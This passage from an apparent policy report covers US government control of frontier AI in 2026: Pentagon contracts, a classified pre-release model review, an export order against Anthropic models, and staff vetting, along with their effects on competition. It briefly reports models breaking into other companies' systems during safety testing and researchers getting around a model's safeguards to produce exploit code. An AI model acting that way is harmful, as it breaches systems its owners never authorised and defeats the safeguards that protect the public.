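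An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders cannot compare it with what Anthropic wanted. OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, which sound much like the restrictions the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

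The wording of the surveillance clause may explain the difference. Tech Policy Press quotes published terms that require compliance with existing surveillance law and prohibit "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. If some mass surveillance is legal, as the Pentagon's position implies, these terms could permit it. Anthropic wanted to prohibit mass surveillance even where it is legal.

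In another of the released documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a military request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on February 6 indicating that they agreed to the contract version with the same number. OpenAI says that the clause comes from an earlier draft, that it rejected the language, and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. The request is well established, since OpenAI itself attributes the clause to the Pentagon, but whether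 OpenAI accepted it remains uncertain.

### The Pentagon's AI portal

GenAI.mil, the portal at the center of the original negotiations, is for unclassified work. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials said then that it would offer models from all four companies. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) gives the dates they arrived.

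| Model | Developer | Added to GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google | December 2025 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | August 31, 2026 |
| Grok | xAI, by then part of SpaceX | August 31, 2026 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Planned, but never added |

Google was the only AI company on the portal for almost nine months. By May, more than 1.3 million people had used the portal, according to the Pentagon. Those users may well stay with Gemini out of habit, although switching between chatbots on the same portal is easy.

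The contract terms, not a lack of technical approval, kept Claude out of the portal. Claude had held the necessary Level 5 authorization since June 2025, six months before the portal opened.

### From one supplier to eight, without the first

At the start of 2026, Claude was the only model from the four companies used in the Pentagon's classified work. Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake even apart from the dispute, because any developer can fall behind. On May 1, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

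If the eight suppliers had equal shares, the HHI would be 1,250, but it is probably much higher. The Pentagon has not published how it divides the work, and some of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so they do not all compete with one another. It was also unclear in May how many were already authorized to operate on classified networks. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some had active contracts while others had only agreed to sign one.

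Classified AI work has still gone to a handful of firms, nearly all very large. The exception is Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models, and even it raised about $2 billion in 2025. As with cloud computing, the number of suppliers rose when the Pentagon decided it wanted more. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the same day it broke with Anthropic, so it had probably lacked a second supplier more because of weak demand than because of security rules.

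The dispute also shows that security requirements can be used to remove an incumbent. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and a product already in use. By its own undisputed account, it had received only positive feedback from government customers, apart from the argument over terms. None of this protected it once the defense secretary lost patience. The Pentagon eventually ended up with more suppliers, but officials could use the same power to leave only one.

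Being designated a supply chain risk is more dangerous for small companies, because fewer of them could survive it. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals ruling widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but the uncertainty it describes is real, because a company now has to consider that a public disagreement over contract terms could count against it.

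### How much the money matters

Anthropic's 2025 agreement could pay at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. When the company announced a funding round in February 2026, it put its annualized revenue at $14 billion. The agreement was therefore worth at most

$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7 percent

of its sales. Income on that scale cannot decide which of the largest developers stays at the frontier. The Pentagon has not disclosed what it pays under the May 2026 agreements, so the current share could be higher. The Bulletin found that nine AI firms had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defense work in the last fiscal year, but that total covers all of their defense work, not just frontier models.

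The same $100 million would triple the revenue of a developer that makes $50 million a year, which could then afford much more computing power. Classified contracts could therefore help a smaller developer catch up, but so far the Pentagon has mostly awarded them to companies that hardly need the income.

Exclusion can cost a company far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times what the agreement could have paid in a year. Most of the lost revenue would have come from other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These are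 Anthropic's own figures, and it had an interest in making the damage look large. In its April ruling, the appeals court in Washington saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

The estimates differ so much partly because the damage depends on how broad the exclusion is. If it covers only the Pentagon's own systems, a frontier developer loses a minor customer. Hegseth's original order would have made every military contractor choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Those contractors include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell AI developers much of their computing power, so the order could have threatened Anthropic's ability to train and run its models.

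## The classified US review of new frontier models

The Pentagon's power over AI developers comes mostly from what it buys. Executive Order 14409 lets national security officials examine a model before its release, which gives them a say before any customer has bought it. The order is five pages long and leaves most of the detail to the unpublished framework.

### What the order says

The text in the Federal Register gives officials 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so it does not test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials also set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model meets it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the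 civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the director can do this without a request from the developer.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would be covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to select the trusted partners that will get the model early. Early access is meant to help these partners make critical infrastructure more secure.

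The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before general release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

The order does not require developers' staff to hold clearances, but it makes the government's access subject to "insider-risk" and confidentiality requirements. It does not define these requirements, and they could later include staff vetting. Developers could also need clearances to see their benchmark results in full if the assessments are classified. Anthropic, which has a Top Secret facility clearance, could presumably learn more about its own result than a start-up without one.

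The order says its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license, but that statement applies only to that section, and officials still have their other powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. Another clause says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disputes its designation cannot rely on the order to challenge it.

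### The unpublished framework

The order replaced a more open arrangement. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had announced testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 assessments. Tillipman notes that the order gave the NSA the decisive judgment instead. A week after the order was signed, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

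The leading developers welcomed the order. OpenAI's Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. The White House canceled a signing ceremony for that draft after technology leaders objected, and the president signed the 30-day version 12 days later.

Almost everything known about the finished framework comes from anonymous sources. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which collects the press reports, a covered model must be closed-source (its developer keeps the trained parameters private) and have advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. Nolan's source described the capability standard as "state-of-the-art" and said that officials had not clearly defined that term or "national-security risk".

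The exemption for open-weight models is not in the order, which does not distinguish between open and closed models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people told Politico the review would focus on the best American products, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. AI labs rely on unreleased models in their own work, so keeping a model in a high-security environment during the review could hurt a lab by limiting employees' use of it. A month without a better programming assistant might hurt the lab more than a month of delayed sales.

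Microsoft attended the August 4 meeting along with the companies named earlier, according to Forlini (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the sources did not know which trusted partners would get early access or whether any foreign governments would qualify.

The framework appears to be unclassified but is still kept secret. A White House official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A smaller developer therefore could not get the document by obtaining a clearance. It would need an invitation, and no published procedure explains how to get one.

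### GPT-5.6 and the government's green light

Officials were influencing releases before they had a framework. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. Altman called it "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

The administration cleared the model for a broad launch 12 days later, according to a July 8 Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government has not published the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them.

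OpenAI may have agreed because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic, whose best models the government had taken off the market two weeks earlier. But OpenAI had promised, within days of the order, to give the government early access to its covered models. Its compliance alone doesn't show whether it felt it had a choice.

The delay set a leading company back 12 days while its rivals could continue selling. During that time, an undisclosed group of customers could use a model that their own competitors could not. Any advantage from early access therefore goes partly to companies that use AI, and the choice of early customers could affect competition among banks or software firms even if it left AI development unchanged. To spread some of the benefit, the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where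 appropriate.

### The records suit and the task force

On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It requested the same records about Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants in the lawsuit that followed on September 1: the Commerce and Treasury departments, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. None had produced any records by then. The cyber director's office had said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

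The group mainly argues that the order classifies only the benchmark and that the government has already shown the framework to private companies. The group asked the judge to order the release of any non-exempt records by September 30. TechRadar reports that the group also wants an injunction against withholding unclassified records.

The argument is strong, but winning might not produce the whole document. Agencies can withhold unclassified records for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, and the Pentagon contracts that The Intercept obtained were heavily redacted. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, two weeks after the date Protect Democracy had proposed.

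By then the president had created another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, and on October 4 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help lead it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI labs to report incidents. If the 120 days began then, they will end in mid-February 2027.

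Clayton's appointment keeps AI oversight close to the intelligence agencies. The June order gave the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, no role in reviewing models. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the president said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies. That is a much wider group than the one at the August meeting. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes the task force as focused on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, so the task force may rely less on voluntary cooperation.

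### Whether the review favors the leaders

Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the administration's conversations. The groups that signed the September letter range from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and Free Press on the left. They disagree about most technology policy, so the letter is unlikely to be a front for one part of the industry. But the signatories were asking to see the framework, so their warning that it will entrench the largest companies is a prediction.

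On the day of the signing, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, published a response by Kristian Stout. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praises the order for rejecting mandatory licensing but warns that the review could become "a bottleneck only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate". Stout cites the 1990s as a precedent, when the government restricted exports of encryption software and promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that gave officials a way to read protected messages. He argues that such security rules can protect incumbents long before anyone admits it.

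One of Stout's arguments is that models seem to get better at finding software flaws gradually, so a single release may add too little risk to justify a review. However, Nolan reports that by early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. These incidents make a review of each new model look much more reasonable, though they do not prove that abilities rise in sudden jumps.

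The review also burdens the leaders in a way that helps their challengers. Suppose a start-up produces an open-weight model as good as the leader's, 180 days after the leader does. If the leader waits 30 days for review and the start-up does not, the start-up's model reaches customers

180 − 30 = 150 days

after the leader's. A long trusted-partner stage would shorten the gap further. Among the leaders themselves, a delay that applies to everyone changes little.

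A small company that builds closed models would lose this advantage once it caught up. It would enter the review without having seen the rules, just as it began to challenge the leaders. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic might already have been through the review several times. The order helps by letting the newcomer ask whether its model is covered, but it sets no deadline for an answer. Secrecy therefore probably does the most harm to the few companies just below the threshold.

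The current framework exempts open-weight developers however good their models become, but they cannot count on the exemption lasting. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best American ones, and if they catch up, officials will have an obvious reason to review them. The exemption also covers Chinese open-weight models, which Nolan describes as the ones that worry Washington most. A start-up planning two years ahead has to guess whether the exemption will survive, and it cannot read the reasons for the rule.

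Nvidia, one of the largest supporters of open models, had staff in the meetings, so not all open-weight developers were excluded from the discussions. Size or political access seems to have mattered at least as much as openness in determining who took part.

### What has happened to smaller firms so far

Two sworn statements in the records suit describe effects on small businesses. Both come from people who build products on other companies' models, not from developers of frontier models.

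Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, a very small company that makes drafting software for lawyers. Rothrock (2026) recounts in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* that the company lost access to one of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June, in the middle of four large projects. The export order caused that loss, not the review framework, and it initially cut off large customers too. But about 100 organizations on an undisclosed list reportedly regained access to a second model early. Legion was not among them, and Rothrock does not know whether any of its competitors were.

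The framework itself creates uncertainty for Legion. Rothrock has to decide whether to take engineers off product development to build backup systems in case another model becomes unavailable overnight. He says this could be prudent or wasteful, depending on the framework's terms. A large company faces the same question but can more easily prepare for both possibilities.

Tom Chavez (2026), a founding partner of the start-up studio super{set}, argues in *Declaration of Tom Chavez* that secret rules favor incumbents because young companies have no government-relations departments, and that the rules discourage investors from funding challengers. He reports that the June suspension hampered product planning at his companies. But he also says his firm is about to finance two new AI companies and form another, so the secrecy had not stopped his investments, though it may make them riskier.

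| Effect on smaller firms | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from talks on the framework | Documented in press reports | Gold |
| 18 days without a model | Documented, but caused by the export order | Rothrock |
| Harder product planning | Reported by those affected, not measured | Rothrock, Chavez |
| Less investment in challengers | Predicted | Chavez |
| Customers preferring reviewed models | Predicted | Nolan |
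| Reviews that only rich companies can manage | Predicted | ICLE |
| Faster catching up by exempt developers | Predicted | Nolan |

Neither Rothrock nor Chavez names an AI developer that lost a customer or an investor because of the framework. The White House finished it only in August 2026, too recently for a change in market shares to be visible. The evidence so far is much stronger for unequal access to the rules than for any effect on competition.

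### Publishing the rules and hiding the tests

Tillipman agrees with the administration that the tests themselves should stay secret. If developers could see the prompts, attack methods and scoring rules, they would quickly train their models to get the desired result. But she argues that this does not justify hiding the standard as well. She would have CAISI publish a common methodology and accredit outside assessors, who would test models in secure facilities. The NSA would contribute its knowledge of threats in a classified annex.

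In defense contracting, only the protected information is classified. The rules for facility clearances are already published in the Code of Federal Regulations, so anyone can find out who decides, which forms to submit and what inspectors will look for. If the government can publish the conditions for handling military secrets, it can probably publish the conditions for a model review.

A useful public version would explain which models are covered, who reviews them, how long each stage lasts, how officials choose trusted partners and how a developer can contest a decision. Publishing this would remove most of the advantage of having attended the August meeting without telling an attacker how the tests work.

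Publishing the threshold is harder to defend than publishing the procedure, because a developer that knew the threshold could try to keep its model's score just below it and avoid review. Secret test questions would make that difficult, and the NSA can designate a model whether or not its developer volunteers. The government could also describe the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the exact score classified.

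The order does not require the framework to be classified, so officials could publish the procedure without declassifying it or amending the order. It is less clear whether the threshold is part of the classified process, so they might have to declassify it or amend the order before publishing it.

### A license in all but name

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export order, the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, also told Nolan that the administration was creating a de facto license.

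A license normally makes it illegal to act without permission, but nothing public indicates that an American developer would break the law by skipping this review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to participate, which would leave gaps in coverage. For Anthropic and OpenAI in June, though, the review differed little from a license, since one had to withdraw its models and the other waited for approval before a full launch. The period since August is harder to judge because outsiders cannot tell whether officials have asked any company to delay or change a model under the framework.

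The government also has leverage as a customer. Tillipman describes three ways it could make the review compulsory for its suppliers. Congress could require it by law, as it did when it told agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. The president could write it into procurement rules. Or individual agencies could favor bidders whose models have been through the review, which needs no new rule and might attract little notice.

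If an agency cannot test two competing AI products for dangerous cyber abilities itself, the official who signs the contract is safer choosing the one that the government has already examined. Once bidders notice this, they will all want a review, and the preference may become a requirement. Tillipman points to FedRAMP, the government's security authorization for cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical condition of selling to them and later entered federal law.

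The open-weight exemption could become a disadvantage if an agency prefers reviewed models. Companies that work with open-weight models told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit them for review. If they cannot, the agency will mark them down for lacking a review they had no way to get. Designation is a warning that a model is powerful, not a certificate that it is safe, but buyers may still treat having been reviewed as a credential.

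Direct sales to the government give officials limited power over the largest developers, since even Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most 0.7 percent of its revenue. Officials can put more pressure on developers through other companies. Under a June 5 presidential memorandum, defense and intelligence agencies must end contracts, where the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against its AI policies, including contracts on which those firms are only subcontractors. A government contractor may therefore want its model supplier to take part in the review, even if the supplier has no government contracts of its own.

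Small developers might be better off with an actual license if the law creating it required published criteria, deadlines and appeals, none of which the present system guarantees. A company that loses a government contract can protest the published terms of the competition, but Tillipman warns that it may have no way to challenge the classified benchmark behind them.

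## The June 2026 export order and the vetting of AI company staff

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order took two Anthropic models off the market. It barred the company from giving the models to any foreign national, including its own employees, without a license. The restriction lasted two weeks and covered the company's best model.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and passed hacking-related requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that defend computer systems.

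Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require a single company to get a license for a particular transaction. The requirement covered any transfer of two Anthropic models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone but kept selling its older ones.

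The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials told the company that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, removing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. However, Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. Officials also maintained that the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's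 Mythos* (2026).

On June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for four days the government restricted it more tightly than Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

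Much of the criticism concerned the order's breadth. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift it within three days, arguing that it could help America's adversaries. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called it "cartoonish", pointing out that the same administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising its product as dangerous. Girnus has a point, since the company had held back the first Mythos model because of its hacking ability. But a dangerous product calls for a rule that covers all similar products, and this order named one company. Anthropic accepts that the government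 should be able to block unsafe releases if it does so through a transparent process set by law.

The order restricted one of the largest developers and not smaller ones, so it did not immediately protect the leading firms. But it showed what resources a company needs to withstand such an order. Anthropic could still sell its older models, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). When the controls ended, the company promised the government dedicated research teams and a significant allocation of computing power. A start-up with one model would have had nothing to sell for 18 days and much less to offer the government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that without a common standard, each lab may have to negotiate alone, so the burden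 will vary from firm to firm.

### When access to a model counts as an export

The order covers employees through an older idea in export law, the "deemed export". If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer there, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, which covers any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Citizens and green-card holders do not count as foreign persons.

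It is doubtful that using a model counts as a "release". A user types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. The essay in the Harvard Law Review compares this to software. The deemed-export rule covers human-readable source code but not the machine-readable version, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that the department published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to control such use, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. Withdrawing the order did not settle these questions, and officials could send a similar letter about another model.

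The law is much clearer for employees who handle the weights themselves, because access to them probably is a release of technology. Khawam and Schnabel describe another risk, which is that a model's answer can itself contain controlled information. For example, an employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon could receive a controlled export even if the model is not controlled.

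Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have dealt with deemed exports for decades through technology control plans, which set out in writing who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. The six elements the Commerce Department looks for are management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel think AI labs can adapt these plans, but should log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Other companies log who opens which file, but those logs would miss controlled information that a model generates and that was never in a file.

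Some employees would still need a license. The exceptions for nationals of partner countries, which apply to certain technology, do not cover Chinese nationals. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. For military technology, the policy is to refuse all licenses for Chinese nationals, so a lab might have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests.

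### Which employees would need a deep check

Khawam and Schnabel propose that labs scale their vetting to the damage an employee could do.

| What the employee can reach | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| No especially sensitive models or tests | Legal status, and a search of government restriction lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of weapons and hacking ability | Review of travel, contacts and business ties with countries of concern |
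| Raw model weights, or controls that can disable safeguards | More rigorous review; for the most sensitive roles, criteria adapted from government clearances, a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

The deepest check resembles a clearance investigation in that it weighs foreign influence and financial vulnerability. Unlike a clearance, it does not require citizenship, so a French researcher with no worrying contacts could pass, while large debts and a secret foreign income could disqualify an American.

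Khawam and Schnabel expect most employees to need only the lightest check. That seems optimistic for a frontier lab, where engineers use unreleased models in their daily work, so the second category could include most of the technical staff. In a company of fifteen, nearly everyone may also have access to the model weights. The scheme would then require the deepest check for almost all of them, unless the company first built internal barriers, which large labs find easier to maintain.

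Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where state law is a further obstacle to vetting staff. An employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since they would have to show a suspected spy the evidence.

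Government help could avoid that problem. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. This help could include sharing intelligence about threats, testing defenses and "assisting with personnel vetting". Officials could keep sensitive evidence to themselves and send the lab only a recommendation, as Khawam and Schnabel suggest. An employee rejected on secret evidence might then find it very hard to contest the decision.

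Free government vetting could help a small developer more than a lab with its own investigators. But the memorandum only allows agencies to offer this help and does not require them to give it to everyone who asks. The help is also meant for the "most cutting-edge" technologies, so a company just below the frontier may not qualify. Government vetting also takes time, as defense contractors know from hiring new staff.

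### How many researchers a nationality rule would affect

Khawam and Schnabel cite a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research center, that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. They also cite MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The tracker also found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers worked at US institutions.

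Neither set of figures shows how many people a nationality rule would exclude. Someone born in India may now be an American citizen, and an American may have studied in Britain. The 70 percent is therefore probably well above the share who are foreign persons under export law. A clearance rule would exclude more people than the June order did, because it would also exclude green-card holders.

Figures for individual companies are scarcer. Anthropic had 219 approved beneficiaries of H-1B visas, which are for specialized foreign workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. The count excludes other visas and may include people who have left. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company warned investors that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our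 personnel". Officials can therefore put pressure on a lab's foreign staff without making any rule about AI models.

Khawam and Schnabel cite a report by The Information that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

### Who could replace excluded staff

A small lab is more likely than a large one to lose something it cannot do without. Suppose that training a frontier model takes five specialties and that half of all qualified people are foreign persons. If a small lab has one expert in each specialty, and their nationalities are independent of one another, the chance that all five may stay is

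(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 percent.

A lab with ten experts in each specialty has a (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent, chance of losing all ten in a given field. Its chance of keeping at least one expert in every field is about 99.5 percent. It would lose half its specialists, which would slow it down badly, but it could still train models.

Both labs would then compete for the same American replacements. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so it could outbid almost any start-up for them. Large labs could also run two workforces, which requires separate code and access, and managers who can coordinate people who are not allowed to discuss their work. A small lab could avoid the problem by hiring only eligible people from the start, but it would give up a large part of the talent pool.

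The rule's scope could reverse this effect. If it applied only to the most capable models, as the June order did, researchers whom the leading developers had to exclude could join developers below the threshold. Those developers would gain talent until their own models were capable enough to fall under the rule. Other researchers would leave the country. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the June order would convince many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. China already recruits such researchers through government programs. A strict rule could therefore leave fewer strong developers in the United States and increase competition from abroad.

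### Theft and insiders

The case for strict vetting starts with the fact that the theft of a frontier model can't be undone. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole product and can remove its safeguards. An insider with access to the weights can copy them without breaking in. For the few roles with that access, wrongly accepting a candidate could lead to the theft of the model, which would hurt the lab much more than losing one employee by wrongly rejecting a candidate.

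In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on suspicion of planting a hidden recorder in a company conference room. He is a Saudi national who joined in 2025, according to Forlini (2026), *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*. Investigators allege that he hid a small circuit board and a microphone behind a television in a room that executives used for meetings, according to *WSJ* (2026), the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. A judge denied him bail on October 19. The FBI was considering economic espionage charges because it feared that he meant to offer secrets to Saudi Arabia, but it acknowledged that he may not have acted on Saudi orders, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*.

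If the allegations are true, they show that insiders at AI labs are a real threat, but they are weaker evidence for a nationality rule. Such a rule would have kept the accused man away from the models, but not necessarily out of the conference room. A review of his foreign contacts might have raised concerns, or it might have found nothing if he acted on his own initiative. Citizenship is also a poor guide to loyalty. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging spies in American history, were citizens with clearances.

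Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from US intelligence to counter espionage by foreign states. A small developer would struggle to do the same. This is a serious argument against exempting small developers from vetting, because a small lab with a frontier model would be easier to steal from, and its model would be just as valuable.

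### What security standards would require

Vetting is only one part of protecting a model. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a policy research organization, studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts on AI and cybersecurity. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, they set out four possible approaches.

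| Approach | Who must comply | What it involves | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | Security plans, inspections and government break-in tests; penalties up to suspension of operations | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Security plans, outside audits and regular scans, scaled to three tiers | Medium |
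| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Self-assessment, outside audits and monitoring; violators can lose their certificates | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Optional help with standards, intelligence, break-in tests and personnel vetting | Low |

The researchers expect government-enforced standards to give the best protection, including against foreign states, and self-regulation to give the least. They do not recommend one approach, because the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks frontier AI could become. NSPM-11's partnerships are closest to self-regulation.

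Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms, and they recommend fitting requirements to a firm's level of risk and its capacity to comply. But their comparison rates the burden on the industry as a whole, so it does not show which approach would be hardest on small developers. Industry certification, for example, gets a good rating because developers would shape the rules. If the largest developers had the most influence, the rules could suit them and still be expensive for other developers.

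The SL5 Standard for AI Security is a stricter model. Its name refers to Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale of defenses for AI developers, which is meant to stop even the most capable states. Khawam and Schnabel report that the standard proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls, much like their own scheme. They discuss it as a security measure and do not estimate its cost. Few developers could meet such a standard without help, so its effect on competition would depend mostly on which models it covered.

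Proportionality is hardest to apply to a small company that has just built a frontier model, because the risk justifies the strictest requirements but the company may only have the capacity to meet lighter ones. Officials could reduce this conflict by offering government vetting and break-in tests to every developer whose model crosses the threshold, not just to the companies they already know.

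## What a security gate costs an AI company compared with computing power

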